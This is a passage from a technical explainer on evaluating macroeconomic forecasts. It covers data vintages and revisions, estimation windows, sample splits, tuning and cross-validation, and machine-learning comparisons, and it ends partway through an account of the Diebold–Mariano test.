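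A *fixed later release*, such as the third GDP estimate, has been revised the same number of times for every quarter. It suits an evaluator who wants more complete source data but still wants the definitions that forecasters had in mind. For GDP, however, most of the revision comes later. Some economists use the first annual revision instead, but it comes sooner after some quarters than others. In July 1967, BEA published the first annual revision for all four quarters of 1966, when the first-quarter figure was about fifteen months old and the fourth-quarter figure only six.

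The outcome can be defined as the *value in force a fixed time after publication*, which avoids counting releases. If r is the date of the first release and L the chosen lag, the outcome is y(t, r + L), the value for period t that was current on that day. Ahmed uses a lag of 180 days. This definition suits series with irregular revisions, but the lag must take account of the agency's revision schedule. BEA's annual update comes in September, so only first- and second-quarter GDP figures normally go through it within 180 days. A one-year lag would include one September update for every quarter.

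The *last value before a benchmark revision* is the most thoroughly revised figure that still uses the forecaster's definitions. It is a fair outcome for judging past forecasters because a forecaster in 1994, for example, could not have predicted the chain-weighted GDP that BEA introduced in 1996. Its drawback is that some quarters are revised far more than others. In Croushore's list of dates, the June 2018 vintage supplies the outcome for every quarter from 2013Q2 to 2018Q1. The oldest of these figures had been through several annual revisions, but the newest was only a third estimate.

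The *latest value* suits people, including policymakers, who want to know what happened to the economy. But it mixes definitions and stages of revision, and an old forecast's score can change whenever the evaluator downloads the data again. Two studies that evaluate the same forecasts five years apart may report different errors for this reason alone.

### How the outcome changes the score

A small model shows how far the scores can differ. Suppose growth, measured from its average, follows

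growth = 0.5 × previous growth + a + b,

where a is news that the agency has when it publishes the first release, and b is news that reaches it afterwards. Each has a variance of 1. The forecaster has only the first release for the latest quarter and forecasts half of it. As in the earlier example with news, the forecast misses some of the latest quarter's late news (here half of b) and all of the next quarter's a. Against the next first release, the expected squared error is

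0.5² × 1 + 1 = 1.25.

The revised value also contains the next quarter's b, so against that value the expected squared error is

1.25 + 1 = 2.25.

In terms of RMSFE, the same forecast scores 1.12 or 1.50.

The general rule follows from splitting the error into the miss on the first release and the later revision. Let F be the first release, R the revision and f the forecast. The squared error against the revised value is

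(F + R − f)² = (F − f)² + R² + 2R(F − f).

With two forecasts f₁ and f₂ of the same quarter, R² cancels, and the difference between their squared errors is

(F − f₁)² − (F − f₂)² + 2R(f₂ − f₁).

The last term averages zero if nobody could have predicted R at the forecast origin. This holds for news, and also for noise unrelated to earlier data. A revision can be predictable once the first release is out and still be unpredictable a month before. If R is unpredictable at the forecast origin, the choice of outcome does not affect which forecast has the lower expected squared error, or by how much.

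The choice of outcome does affect the RMSFE ratio that most studies report. A rival model that received the revised figure for the latest quarter would miss only a and b. Its expected squared error would be 1.00 on first releases and 2.00 on revised values, each 0.25 below the first forecaster's. But its RMSFE would be 11 percent lower on first releases and only 6 percent lower on revised values, because the unpredictable revision adds the same amount to both models' expected squared errors there.

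Revisions that average zero can still change which forecast ranks better by mean absolute error, as Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021) prove in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*. Suppose the first release is always 0, and later revisions add 1 point two-thirds of the time and subtract 2 points otherwise. On first releases, a forecast of 0 is perfect and a forecast of 1 is always 1 point too high. On revised values, the forecast of 0 has a mean absolute error of 1.33, and the forecast of 1 has a lower one of 1.00. By mean squared error, the forecast of 0 ranks better on both first releases (0 against 1) and revised values (2 against 3).

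Hoga and Dimitriadis urge "extreme caution" with published rankings that use absolute errors of revised variables, but the example is deliberately lopsided. In their own simulation, which had symmetrical errors, measurement error shifted the difference between two forecasts by only 0.005, and they used samples of 5,000 or more forecasts to make the effect visible. In a macroeconomic test with a hundred forecasts, the problem probably matters only if revisions are strongly skewed.

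### Whether rankings change in practice

Koenig and colleagues scored their GDP forecasts against the January 1999 vintage, and they also report results for two early releases. The table gives the RMSFE for the same 32 quarters.

| Outcome | Indicator model, real-time vintages | Blue Chip consensus | Indicator model, end-of-sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| First GDP release | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| Third GDP release | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.27 |
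| January 1999 vintage | 1.40 | 1.48 | 1.71 |

Early releases are much easier to predict, and the order of the three forecasts is the same in every row. The best model's lead over Blue Chip is 21 percent on the first release and 5 percent on the 1999 vintage, a change in the direction the algebra suggests. The gap in mean squared error changes less, at 0.37, 0.40 and 0.23 in the three rows, although it should stay constant only on average. A reader who saw only the bottom row would call the model and the consensus about equal.

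The Survey of Professional Forecasters provides a longer record. Stark (2010), in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, scored its forecasts for 1985 to 2007 against five versions of the outcome. He compared their accuracy with that of an autoregression fitted on the data vintages panelists had at the time. In the results for output growth below, a ratio under 1 means the survey was more accurate.

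| Outcome | Survey RMSFE, current quarter | Ratio to AR, current quarter | Ratio to AR, two quarters ahead | Ratio to AR, four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 1.40 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| One quarter later | 1.68 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Five quarters later | 1.84 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Nine quarters later | 1.87 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 2010 vintage | 1.92 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

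The survey's error for the current quarter rises by more than a third from the top row to the bottom, but the survey is more accurate than the autoregression in every row. Its current-quarter lead is significant on first releases (P = 0.023) but not on the 2010 vintage (P = 0.168). Two and four quarters ahead, the ratio of the two errors crosses 1 on the 2010 vintage, but none of the differences at those horizons is close to statistical significance, so neither forecast is clearly more accurate.

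By contrast, the survey's error for GDP price inflation stayed between 0.83 and 0.86 against all five outcomes. Its error for consumer spending generally fell as BEA revised the data, as one would expect if the first release contains noise. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* still uses five outcomes, and its files include the forecasts and outcomes so that users can recalculate the errors with whichever outcome they prefer.

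Hoga and Dimitriadis tested the condition behind these stable rankings, that the differences between measures of the outcome are unpredictable, for US GDP growth from 1985 to 2019. They compared six measures, including early releases, the latest vintage and an income-based estimate. Only 2 of 75 tests rejected unpredictability at the 5 percent level, fewer than expected by chance.

They also asked which outcome makes it easiest to tell a better forecast from a worse one. They compared forecasts of the same quarter made one, two and four quarters ahead, expecting the more recent forecast to be more accurate. The latest vintage gave a smaller P value than the first release in all 12 comparisons, which they attribute to its greater accuracy. Stark's current-quarter result suggests the opposite. If revisions to GDP are mostly news, the first release should distinguish forecasts better, because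 later news only adds variation to the scores. Neither study shows conclusively which outcome best distinguishes better GDP forecasts from worse ones.

Croushore found a case where the condition fails and the ranking reverses. He tried to improve the survey's forecasts of the profit share by adding the average error of the past ten years, calculated from the data available at each date. The correction raised the RMSFE by 33 percent when the forecasts were scored against the third release, but lowered it by 7 percent (P = 0.002) when they were scored against the latest vintage.

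Revisions to the profit share were mostly upward. The survey's forecasts were on average only 0.05 percentage points too low against the third release, but 1.21 points too low against the latest vintage, for a share that ranged from about 4 to 12 percent. The correction added some of that upward revision to every forecast, which makes the forecasts more useful for predicting the revised figure but less useful for predicting the early one. Croushore suggests that early profit figures may not be the best possible predictions of later ones.

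Götz, Hecq and Urbain (2014), in *Combining distributions of real-time forecasts*, offer less conclusive evidence. They forecast US GNP growth with an autoregression and six models that combined quarterly data with monthly industrial production and daily stock prices. They forecast each quarter again from every later monthly vintage and compared each forecast with the value in the same vintage. They then weighted the models by how closely the spread of their forecasts matched the spread of published values.

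For 1995 to 1999, the models ranked first and fourth by RMSFE on the latest vintage swapped places when ranked by combination weight, and the autoregression fell from third to sixth. Götz and colleagues conclude that model rankings are sensitive to the vintage. But the two rankings also use different measures of accuracy, and the weights accumulate results since 1986, while each RMSFE covers only 20 quarters. The weights also reflect how much a model adds to a combination, so a good model can get a low weight if a similar one is already included. The study therefore does not isolate the effect of the choice of outcome.

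### Hindsight can help or hurt

The choice of outcome also affects how much a model gains from seeing revised data too early. Ahmed demonstrated this only in simulation, using two monthly series whose first releases contain a persistent error that shrinks over four published versions in 180 days. He used an autoregression to forecast each series for 24 months, giving 48 forecasts per outcome. He ran it once with the data available at each forecast origin and once with later revisions of the same months' data.

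| Outcome | Mean absolute error, data as available | Mean absolute error, later revisions substituted | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value after 180 days | 0.748 | 0.671 | −0.077 (−0.203 to 0.045) |
| First release | 0.979 | 1.173 | +0.194 (0.017 to 0.362) |

The interval for the improvement on the 180-day value includes zero, so that gain may be chance, but the interval for the loss on first releases excludes zero. The loss occurs because the revised data no longer contain errors that help to predict first releases. If last month's first release was too high and such errors persist, the next first release will probably be too high as well, and the data available at the time contain this error.

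A latest-data test can therefore make a model look worse than it was in real time, at least when the evaluator scores it on first releases. The size of the effect in this simulation depends on how Ahmed designed the errors, and real agencies' errors may be less persistent.

### Outcomes that are not yet known

Each row of a model's training data includes an outcome, called its *label*. If the label is the value after 180 days, a row can enter the training data at origin o only if r + 180 ≤ o.

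A forecaster who fits a model of 180-day values of job growth on 15 June 2025 has to drop the rows for December 2024 to May 2025. BLS had already published first releases for those months, but 180-day values existed only for months first released by 17 December 2024, which means up to November. Using the current figures for the six missing months instead would mix lightly revised labels with older, more heavily revised ones.

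If the outcome is the last value published before a benchmark revision, evaluators may have to wait five years for it. For any quarter after the first quarter of 2018, nobody could know which value that would be until BEA's benchmark revision of September 2023.

Fitting on first releases, as Koenig and colleagues recommend, avoids the wait for revised figures. But for a series like the profit share, a model fitted that way would miss the upward revisions, and losing some recent rows may do less harm. Ahmed's simulations give a rough idea of how much harm. Averaged over five simulated data sets, the autoregression's mean absolute error rose from 0.973 with a 90-day label to 1.046 with a 365-day label. The longer lag also changes the outcome, so the increase is not due to the missing rows alone.

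A model that forecasts both the first release and the 180-day value needs two labels per row. Ahmed's program uses a row for training only once both exist, which keeps the comparison simple but leaves out recent first releases that the model could have learned from. He suggests adding each label to the training data as soon as it is available.

Because of the same delay, an evaluator whose test ends today cannot yet score forecasts of figures first published in the last 180 days, and should leave them out and report how many there are. For GDP growth, scoring them against the latest value instead would make recent forecasts look better than older ones, because forecasters predict early releases more accurately than revised figures. Scoring every forecast against the latest vintage has the same effect on the last few years of any test, so a model may seem to have improved only because BEA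 has not finished revising the data.

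## Sample windows, tuning and equal treatment of competing models

The evaluator also decides how much history each model learns from and when the scored forecasts begin. Both decisions can change which model wins.

### Expanding and rolling windows

With an *expanding window*, the evaluator refits the model at each forecast origin on all the data from the start of the sample. With a *rolling window*, the evaluator refits it on only the most recent observations, so a 120-month window drops January 1990 when it adds January 2000. Some studies use a *fixed window*, fitting the model once and never updating it.

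Suppose a model forecasts inflation with its past average, and mean inflation fell from 4 percent to 2 percent sixty months ago, after 240 months at the higher level. An expanding window gives (240 × 4 + 60 × 2)/300 = 3.6 percent, which is 1.6 points too high, while a 60-month window gives about 2 percent. If the mean had not changed, the short window would be worse because it uses fewer data. If monthly noise were independent with a standard deviation of 3 points, the short window's average would have a standard error of 0.39 points, compared with 0.17 for the expanding window.

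Forecasters rarely know which case they are in. In *Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, Inoue, Jin and Rossi ask whether someone forecasting inflation in 2014 should use the last 30 years of data or the last ten, and propose a method for choosing. Many researchers simply pick a length. In *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, Rossi and Inoue (2012) list the windows used in the exchange rate literature, which include monthly windows of 93, 120 and 216 observations and quarterly windows of 42, 45, 59 and 104.

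This freedom makes it easy to find a window that favours a new model, even unintentionally. Rossi and Inoue simulated tests, each with 200 observations, in which the model had no real advantage. When a researcher tried every window from 30 to 170 observations and reported the best result, that result was significant at the 5 percent level in 18 to 25 percent of cases. Trying only five window lengths still produced false findings more than 13 percent of the time.

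Their remedy is to calculate the test statistic for every window size from 15 to 85 percent of the sample and take the largest. The threshold must be higher than usual because the largest of many statistics is high even by chance. For a two-sided 5 percent test of two separate models, it is 2.75 rather than 1.96. A researcher with no view on the best window can instead use the average of the statistics, with a threshold of 1.74.

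Correcting for a search over window lengths does not always weaken a result, because a single arbitrary window can also hide a real improvement. With a 120-month window, an exchange-rate model based on central banks' interest-rate rules beat a random walk (a forecast of no change) for Canada and the United Kingdom. When Rossi and Inoue allowed for all window lengths, they found much more evidence of predictability, mainly at short windows.

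### Where the scoring starts

The choice of first forecast date can make a model look better than it is. *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* (Hansen and Timmermann, 2012) compares a benchmark regression with a rival that adds irrelevant predictors, both estimated on expanding windows. If a researcher tries every starting point between 10 and 90 percent of the sample and keeps the most favourable result, a 5 percent test wrongly favours the rival 15 percent of the time with one extra predictor and nearly 22 percent with five. These false positives tend to come from late starting points, which leave few forecasts to evaluate. The same bias can arise when each researcher tries only one starting date, if journals favour positive results and so publish the studies whose dates happened to favour the rival.

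Their example forecasts monthly US inflation with data for 1960–2007. The benchmark is an autoregression with two lags, and the rival adds four factors that summarize 131 other series. When scoring starts in the mid-1970s, the P value is close to 1, so there is no evidence that the factors help. It falls below 0.10 for starting dates between 1980 and 1982, and its minimum over all dates is about 0.02. A researcher who happened to start scoring in those years could have reported that the factors improve inflation forecasts.

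Hansen and Timmermann take the smallest P value over all starting dates and compare it with a stricter threshold. For significance at the 5 percent level, the threshold is 0.013 with one extra predictor and lower with more. The inflation result fails this test, and it still fails when they discard all data before 1983 to avoid the change in monetary policy. Their finding that dividend yields help to predict US stock returns passes, with a smallest P value below 0.001.

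They also find that a test detects a real improvement most reliably when scoring starts early, but an early start leaves a short first training sample. The table shows this trade-off for monthly data from January 1960 to December 2024 with an expanding window. The third column uses the rule of thumb that, in stable linear regressions, estimating k coefficients from n observations raises the expected squared error by about k/n.

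| First month forecast | Months of training data | Extra squared error from estimating 20 coefficients | Months scored | Recessions that began in the scored period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1970 | 120 | 17% | 660 | 7 |
| January 1980 | 240 | 8% | 540 | 6 |
| January 1990 | 360 | 6% | 420 | 4 |
| January 2000 | 480 | 4% | 300 | 3 |
| January 2010 | 600 | 3% | 180 | 1 |

Starting the evaluation period early handicaps models with many parameters, although the handicap shrinks as the estimation window expands. Starting late leaves so few recessions that the ranking can depend on a single episode. For a test on latest data, starting around 1980 is a reasonable compromise, especially if the researcher also reports results by decade. A vintage test on FRED-MD has to start later because its archive of vintages begins later.

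Francis Diebold, co-author of the 1991 study of the leading index, objects to holding back data. He argues that in the settings Hansen and Timmermann consider, a full-sample comparison would detect improvements more reliably, and that splitting the sample brings no extra benefit. The objection is weaker for machine learning, because a flexible method can fit almost any past sample closely and a full-sample comparison would reward it for doing so.

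### Forecasts several periods ahead

Forecasts more than one period ahead can be iterated or direct. An *iterated* forecast applies a one-period model repeatedly, feeding each forecast back in as if it were data. A *direct* forecast uses a separate equation for each horizon. The equation for growth four quarters ahead, for example, regresses growth on the data available four quarters earlier.

Leroux, Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2017), in *Forecasting economic activity in data-rich environment*, explain that the iterated and direct methods give the same forecasts in large samples if the autoregression is correct. In small samples, the iterated method does better if the model is correct, but the direct method is safer if it is not.

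In the earlier example with noisy first releases, the model is wrong because measurement error lowers the best one-quarter coefficient from 0.8 to 0.64. Iterating four times gives 0.64⁴ = 0.17. The best coefficient four quarters ahead is 0.8⁴ × 4/5 = 0.33, because measurement error weakens the relationship only once. A direct regression estimates this coefficient, but iteration raises the RMSFE by only about 1.4 percent.

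With the direct method, selecting training rows by the date of their predictors can cause far larger errors in a test. Each row pairs the predictors of month s with an outcome h months later. As with revised outcomes, the evaluator may use a row at forecast origin t only if the agency had already published its outcome. Suppose a forecaster at the end of December 2007 wants to predict the growth of industrial production over 12 months. The newest figure is for November 2007, so the last usable row has predictors from November 2006. A program that selects rows by predictor date would also include the next 12 rows, whose outcomes run to November 2008, and would therefore estimate the model on data from the recession it is supposed to forecast.

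The iterated model is fitted on one-month changes and can use data up to November 2007. A direct model is always fitted on older examples, and the gap widens with the horizon.

Long horizons also make a test look more informative than it is. Twelve-month growth to June and twelve-month growth to July share 11 months, so their forecast errors are usually similar. A test with 456 monthly forecasts of growth over the next 24 months covers 38 years but only 19 non-overlapping periods. Significance tests have to allow for this overlap.

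### Tuning as part of the forecast

Most machine-learning methods have settings that the fitting procedure does not estimate, such as the number of lags or the strength of a penalty on large coefficients. Choosing these settings is called *tuning*, and, like fitting, it has to use only data that were available at the forecast date. A researcher who tunes a model once on data for 1960–2024 has used the outcomes of 2008 to choose the model that forecasts 2008.

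The evaluator should tune at each forecast origin, or at regular intervals, using only the data available then. In *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020) compared three approaches to tuning. They retuned only every two years but refitted the coefficients as new data arrived.

*Information criteria* score a model by its fit to the training data, minus a penalty for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalizes extra parameters more heavily than the Akaike criterion (AIC). Both are quick to compute, but many machine-learning methods have no simple parameter count to penalize.

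*Time-ordered validation* imitates forecasting inside the training sample. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues held back the last 25 percent of the data available at the forecast origin, fitted each candidate setting on the rest, and chose the one with the smallest errors on the held-back data. In January 1980, they had 240 months of data and used the last 60 to choose the settings.

*K-fold cross-validation* splits the training rows at random into K groups, here five, and predicts each group with a model fitted on the other four. All rows are used to choose the settings, but the model may predict 1965 from data for 1964 and 1966. This does not leak information into the final test, because every row predates the forecast origin. However, neighbouring rows resemble each other, so a model that memorizes nearby rows looks better in validation than it will in real forecasting.

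Christoph Bergmeir, Rob Hyndman and Bonsoo Koo showed in 2018 that K-fold cross-validation is valid for some autoregressions. The model may use only the series' own past values, the series must be stationary (its average and variability do not change over time), and the model's errors must be uncorrelated over time, which usually requires including enough lags. When the errors are uncorrelated, those in neighbouring rows don't help predict the error in the held-out row, so training on the neighbours gives the model no unfair advantage. With too few lags, the errors can remain correlated, and K-fold can make the model look more accurate than it is.

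Direct forecasts of 12-month growth do not meet these conditions, because the errors of neighbouring rows overlap. With five random groups, about 96 percent of held-out rows have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data, and the two outcomes share 11 of their 12 months. It is safer to hold out whole blocks of months and leave a gap of h − 1 rows on either side. The result also does not cover models that use other series as predictors.

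Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tuned linear models in four ways and compared their out-of-sample R², the share of the outcome's variation that the forecasts explain. On monthly data, K-fold cross-validation was as accurate as BIC on average, while time-ordered validation lowered R² by about 1.4 points for models with many predictors and 1.3 points for autoregressions. Across all the models that need cross-validation, K-fold was at least as good as time-ordered validation for almost all targets and horizons. Time-ordered validation did worst in recessions, probably because the settings had been tuned on a recent expansion.

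In their quarterly results, however, linear models with many predictors lost 8.3 points of R² when tuned by K-fold rather than BIC, and 6.7 points when tuned by time-ordered validation. Quarterly samples have a third as many observations, so the chosen settings depend more on chance. Their advice to use standard K-fold is sound for monthly data, but with a short quarterly sample BIC is the better choice for a linear model.

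Choosing a model by time-ordered validation is also inefficient in theory. Diebold (2017) highlights work by Keisuke Hirano and Jonathan Wright that explains why and shows that *bagging*, which averages models fitted on many random resamples of the data, considerably reduces the inefficiency.

The evaluator has to run any tuning method using only the data vintage available at each forecast origin. As Ahmed points out, a proof that cross-validation works for some autoregressions does not justify using later vintages.

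### Separating the ingredients of machine learning

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues built 46 models that differ in four features, so that they could estimate what each feature contributes. Many studies instead compare a few complete methods and report which performs best, without explaining why.

One study used 134 monthly US series from FRED-MD, covering January 1960 to December 2017. It forecast industrial production, the unemployment rate, consumer prices, housing starts, and the gap between the ten-year Treasury yield and the federal funds rate. It used an expanding window to make direct forecasts 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months ahead for 1980–2017, giving 456 forecasts for each target and horizon. Most models came in two versions, one using only the target's own past and one adding a few factors that summarize the whole panel.

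The four features were:

- nonlinearity, through random forests or *kernel ridge regression*, which bases a forecast on how closely current conditions resemble each past month
- regularization, meaning how a model with many predictors avoids fitting noise: either by using a few factors, or by shrinking all coefficients (ridge), setting many of them to zero (lasso), or combining the two (elastic net)
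- the tuning method
- the loss function used in fitting, either squared errors or that of *support vector regression*, which ignores small errors and penalizes large ones in proportion to their size

The table shows the RMSFE for the unemployment rate relative to an autoregression tuned by BIC. All the models in the table were tuned by K-fold cross-validation, so most neighbouring rows differ in only one feature.

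| Predictors and method | 1 month | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own past, linear | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Own past, kernel | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Factors, linear | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Factors, random forest | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Factors, kernel | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Factors, kernel, support vector loss | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
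| All series, lasso | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Nonlinearity contributed most, raising the out-of-sample R² by up to 23 points, mainly at longer horizons. One month ahead, the linear factor model forecast unemployment as well as the nonlinear ones, but a year ahead the kernel method's error was 12 percent lower than the linear model's. The type of nonlinearity mattered less when the models included the factors. Without them, random forests improved the forecasts of industrial production and inflation but worsened those of the other three targets, while the kernel method improved all five.

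The alternative forms of regularization did not beat the factors on average, and choosing a few individual series could lower R² by up to 20 points. The support vector loss usually made forecasts worse. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues conclude that the success of support vector regression in earlier studies came from its nonlinearity. The tuning method mattered much less than nonlinearity.

The gains from nonlinearity were largest when economic uncertainty was high, credit was tight or house prices were falling. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues add in the 2022 journal version that nonlinear methods also improve forecasts of the full range of possible outcomes. The gains were smaller in Canadian data for 2000–2017, which they attribute partly to Canada not having had a housing crash. The evidence for these explanations comes from a few episodes, because the US sample contains only one housing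 collapse on the scale of 2007–09.

The study uses the latest data instead of historical vintages. Because every model used the same revised data, the comparison between features is more reliable than the error levels. It also helps that the largest gains come at horizons of nine months or more, since Pfarrhofer's rankings from vintages and from the latest data mostly agreed a year ahead. However, flexible methods might depend more than his vector autoregressions on details that revisions change.

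### The pandemic months

The sample used by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues ends before the most extreme observations in the US data. The unemployment rate rose from 4.4 percent in March 2020 to 14.8 percent in April, then fell to 13.2 percent in May. It usually changes by one or two tenths of a point a month.

A single month like this can determine the outcome of a test. Suppose a benchmark has an error of 0.15 points in each of 299 ordinary months and 10 points in April 2020, while a rival has errors of 0.135 points in the ordinary months, 10 percent smaller, and 10.4 points in April 2020.

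| Measure | Benchmark | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSFE, all 300 months | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| RMSFE without April 2020 | 0.15 | 0.135 | 0.90 |
| Mean absolute error, all 300 months | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.93 |

April 2020 supplies 94 percent of the benchmark's total squared error, so the first row mostly compares two forecasts of that month, both of which failed completely. Leaving the month out gives a better picture of ordinary accuracy but removes the kind of event in which forecasts matter most. A researcher should report both results and choose the excluded months by date or by a general rule, never by which months hurt the new model. For 12-month changes, excluding March to June 2020 removes 15 monthly forecasts, because each of those months falls in 12 overlapping outcomes.

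The same months also distort fitting. Suppose the monthly change in unemployment has a coefficient of 0.5 on the previous month's change, estimated from 240 ordinary months in which it had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Adding the row that pairs April's rise of 10.4 points with May's fall of 1.6 changes the coefficient to

(4.8 − 16.6)/(9.6 + 108.2) = −0.10.

All later forecasts would then expect a rise in unemployment to reverse itself. There are three usual responses.

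Dropping the pandemic rows restores the old coefficient, but each month also appears as a lag in later rows. In an autoregression with 12 lags, four pandemic months appear in 16 rows, as outcomes or as predictors. Dropping these rows also makes prediction intervals too narrow, because the estimation sample no longer includes such shocks.

*Down-weighting* keeps the rows but limits their influence. If errors in those months are 20 times their usual size, the efficient weight is 1/20², or 1/400. In the example this gives a coefficient of 0.48, so the point forecasts are almost the same as they are with the row dropped.

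*Modelling* the episode means letting the size of shocks vary over time, so that the model gives volatile months less weight and widens its intervals while volatility stays high. This is the most complete solution, but it adds parameters, and no such model could have widened its intervals before the first shock arrived.

Any rule for handling extreme observations must be one that a forecaster could have applied at the time. In May 2020, nobody knew how long the disruption would last, so dropping exactly the worst months from the training data at that forecast origin uses hindsight. The choice of rule can also favour some methods over others. A standard random forest averages past outcomes, so it cannot forecast a rise larger than any in its training data. Dropping April 2020 lowers that limit, whereas a linear model has no such limit. The evaluator should therefore apply the same rule to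 every model, or test each model under several rules.

### Conditions of a fair contest

A comparison of methods is informative only if nothing else differs between the competitors. In the unemployment results above, a kernel model with factors has an error 17 percent below that of the linear autoregression a year ahead. A linear model with the same factors already lowers the error by 6 percent, so a study that compared only the kernel model and the autoregression might credit machine learning with the whole gain. Giving every method the same information set means using the same series as well as the same cut-off date, or at least including a linear competitor that uses the additional data.

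The window length is part of the information set too. Pretrained forecasting models take a stretch of recent history, called the *context window*, as input. *MACROCAST* compares this to an estimation window and sets it at up to ten years of monthly data. If the benchmark uses data starting in 1960, differences in accuracy may come from the difference in window length. A benchmark with a ten-year window would show whether they do.

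All models should also be scored on the same outcome and dates. If one method fails to produce forecasts in some months, perhaps because a series is missing, its average score may leave out the months that were hardest to forecast. Ahmed recommends scoring only the dates for which every model has a forecast and reporting how many dates that excludes.

The *refitting schedule* matters because a model with old coefficients is at a disadvantage when the economy changes. Frequent refitting is difficult for models that need a lot of computation. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues left neural networks out of their main comparison because repeated tuning was impractical, while *MACROCAST* has only about one million parameters and takes nine minutes to adapt to a new vintage. Fitting a large network once and the benchmark every month is a legitimate way to compare two forecasting systems as people might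 run them, but it cannot show which method learns more from the same data. A second run with the benchmark on the network's schedule would show that.

*Transformations* need the same care. Faust and Wright's results showed that forecasting the change in inflation instead of inflation itself can alter the error by more than a new method does. A researcher who tries both for the new model should also try both for the benchmark.

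Unequal *tuning budgets* can bias comparisons between models. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of a model that are all as accurate as the benchmark, and chance moves each measured RMSFE ratio independently by about 3 percent. The best version will then appear nearly 6 percent better than the benchmark on average. A fairer approach is to give each method the same tuning data and retuning dates, and to report every version scored. Giving each method the same number of settings to try would not be fair, because an autoregression has little to tune except its lags.

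The benchmark has to be simple and hard to beat. Leroux and colleagues found that the best of their many models for changes in inflation was an ARMA(1,1), an autoregression with one lag plus a correction for the last forecast error, which outperformed the methods that used large data sets. Beating an autoregression with one lag is therefore weak evidence for a new inflation model. Where an iterated version of the benchmark is stronger, the comparison should include it too. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues left out vector autoregressions because iterated forecasts were not comparable with direct ones, which makes sense for isolating the features of a method but not for finding the best forecast.

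Researchers should make design choices, such as lags, penalties and predictors, on earlier years and keep them fixed for the final test, as in Ahmed's protocol. With data starting in 1960, a researcher might fit the first models on 1960–1979, compare designs on 1980–1999 and score the final versions from 2000 onward.

Even careful studies can break this rule. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues chose to forecast inflation rather than its change, partly because inflation was mostly stable in their test period and their best models had smaller errors that way. A forecaster in 1980, after fifteen years of mostly rising inflation, would not have had this evidence.

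Freezing the design leaves fewer forecasts to score, but it prevents the most direct form of hindsight, which is choosing a design because it scored well on the same forecasts that the study reports.

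## Testing whether one forecaster is more accurate

When two models are equally good, one will usually have a smaller RMSFE by chance. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, economists mostly use a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, or a later test based on it.

### The Diebold–Mariano statistic

The test uses the *loss difference* d, which is one forecast's squared error minus another's for the same period. In the GDP example, with first releases as the outcome, the AR benchmark's squared errors minus the rival's are −0.3, 2.9, 1.2 and −0.4. The average is 0.85, so the rival was more accurate on average, although it was worse in two of the four quarters.

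Under the null hypothesis, the expected loss difference is zero. To judge whether the average d̄ over n forecasts is far from zero, the researcher needs its standard error. Let γ₀ be the variance of d, and γₖ the covariance between two loss differences k periods apart (the *autocovariance*). The variance of an average is the sum of the covariances between all its terms, divided by n². Each pair of periods counts twice, so

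Var(d̄) ≈ (γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …)/n.

Forecasts several periods ahead almost always have such covariances. A forecast of March from December data misses the shocks of January, February and March. A forecast of April from January data misses those of February, March and April, so the two errors share two months of shocks. If the forecasts are good, errors made h periods ahead overlap only when they are fewer than h periods apart, and the sum can stop at γₕ₋₁:

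DM = d̄ / √[(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γₕ₋₁)/n].

Suppose a researcher has 100 forecasts made three periods ahead, with an average loss difference of 0.20 and autocovariances γ₀ = 1.0, γ₁ = 0.6 and γ₂ = 0.3. Ignoring the overlap gives

0.20/√(1.0/100) = 2.0,

which is just significant at the 5 percent level. The sum of the covariances is 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2.8, so the correct statistic is

0.20/√(2.8/100) = 1.20.

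In small samples this still rejects a true null too often. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed multiplying it by

√{[n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n]/n} = √(95.06/100) = 0.975,

which gives 1.17, and comparing the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The P value is now about 0.25, where the naive calculation gave 0.05. A 95 percent interval for the true loss difference runs from −0.14 to 0.54, so the data are consistent with a sizeable advantage for the second forecast and a small one for the first. This version of the test remains common. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) uses it to compare machine-learning and traditional forecasts of Canadian unemployment and inflation.

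The estimated variance can be negative. If γ₁ were −0.4 and γ₂ were −0.2, the sum would be 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.4 = −0.2, and the statistic would be undefined. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that this happens often in samples of realistic size. A common solution, by Whitney Newey and Kenneth West, gives distant autocovariances less weight, which keeps the estimate from going negative. But with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the statistic in the original example rises from 1.20 to 1.41 before the small-sample correction, because the weights also remove part of the true overlap.

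### Comparing forecasts and comparing models

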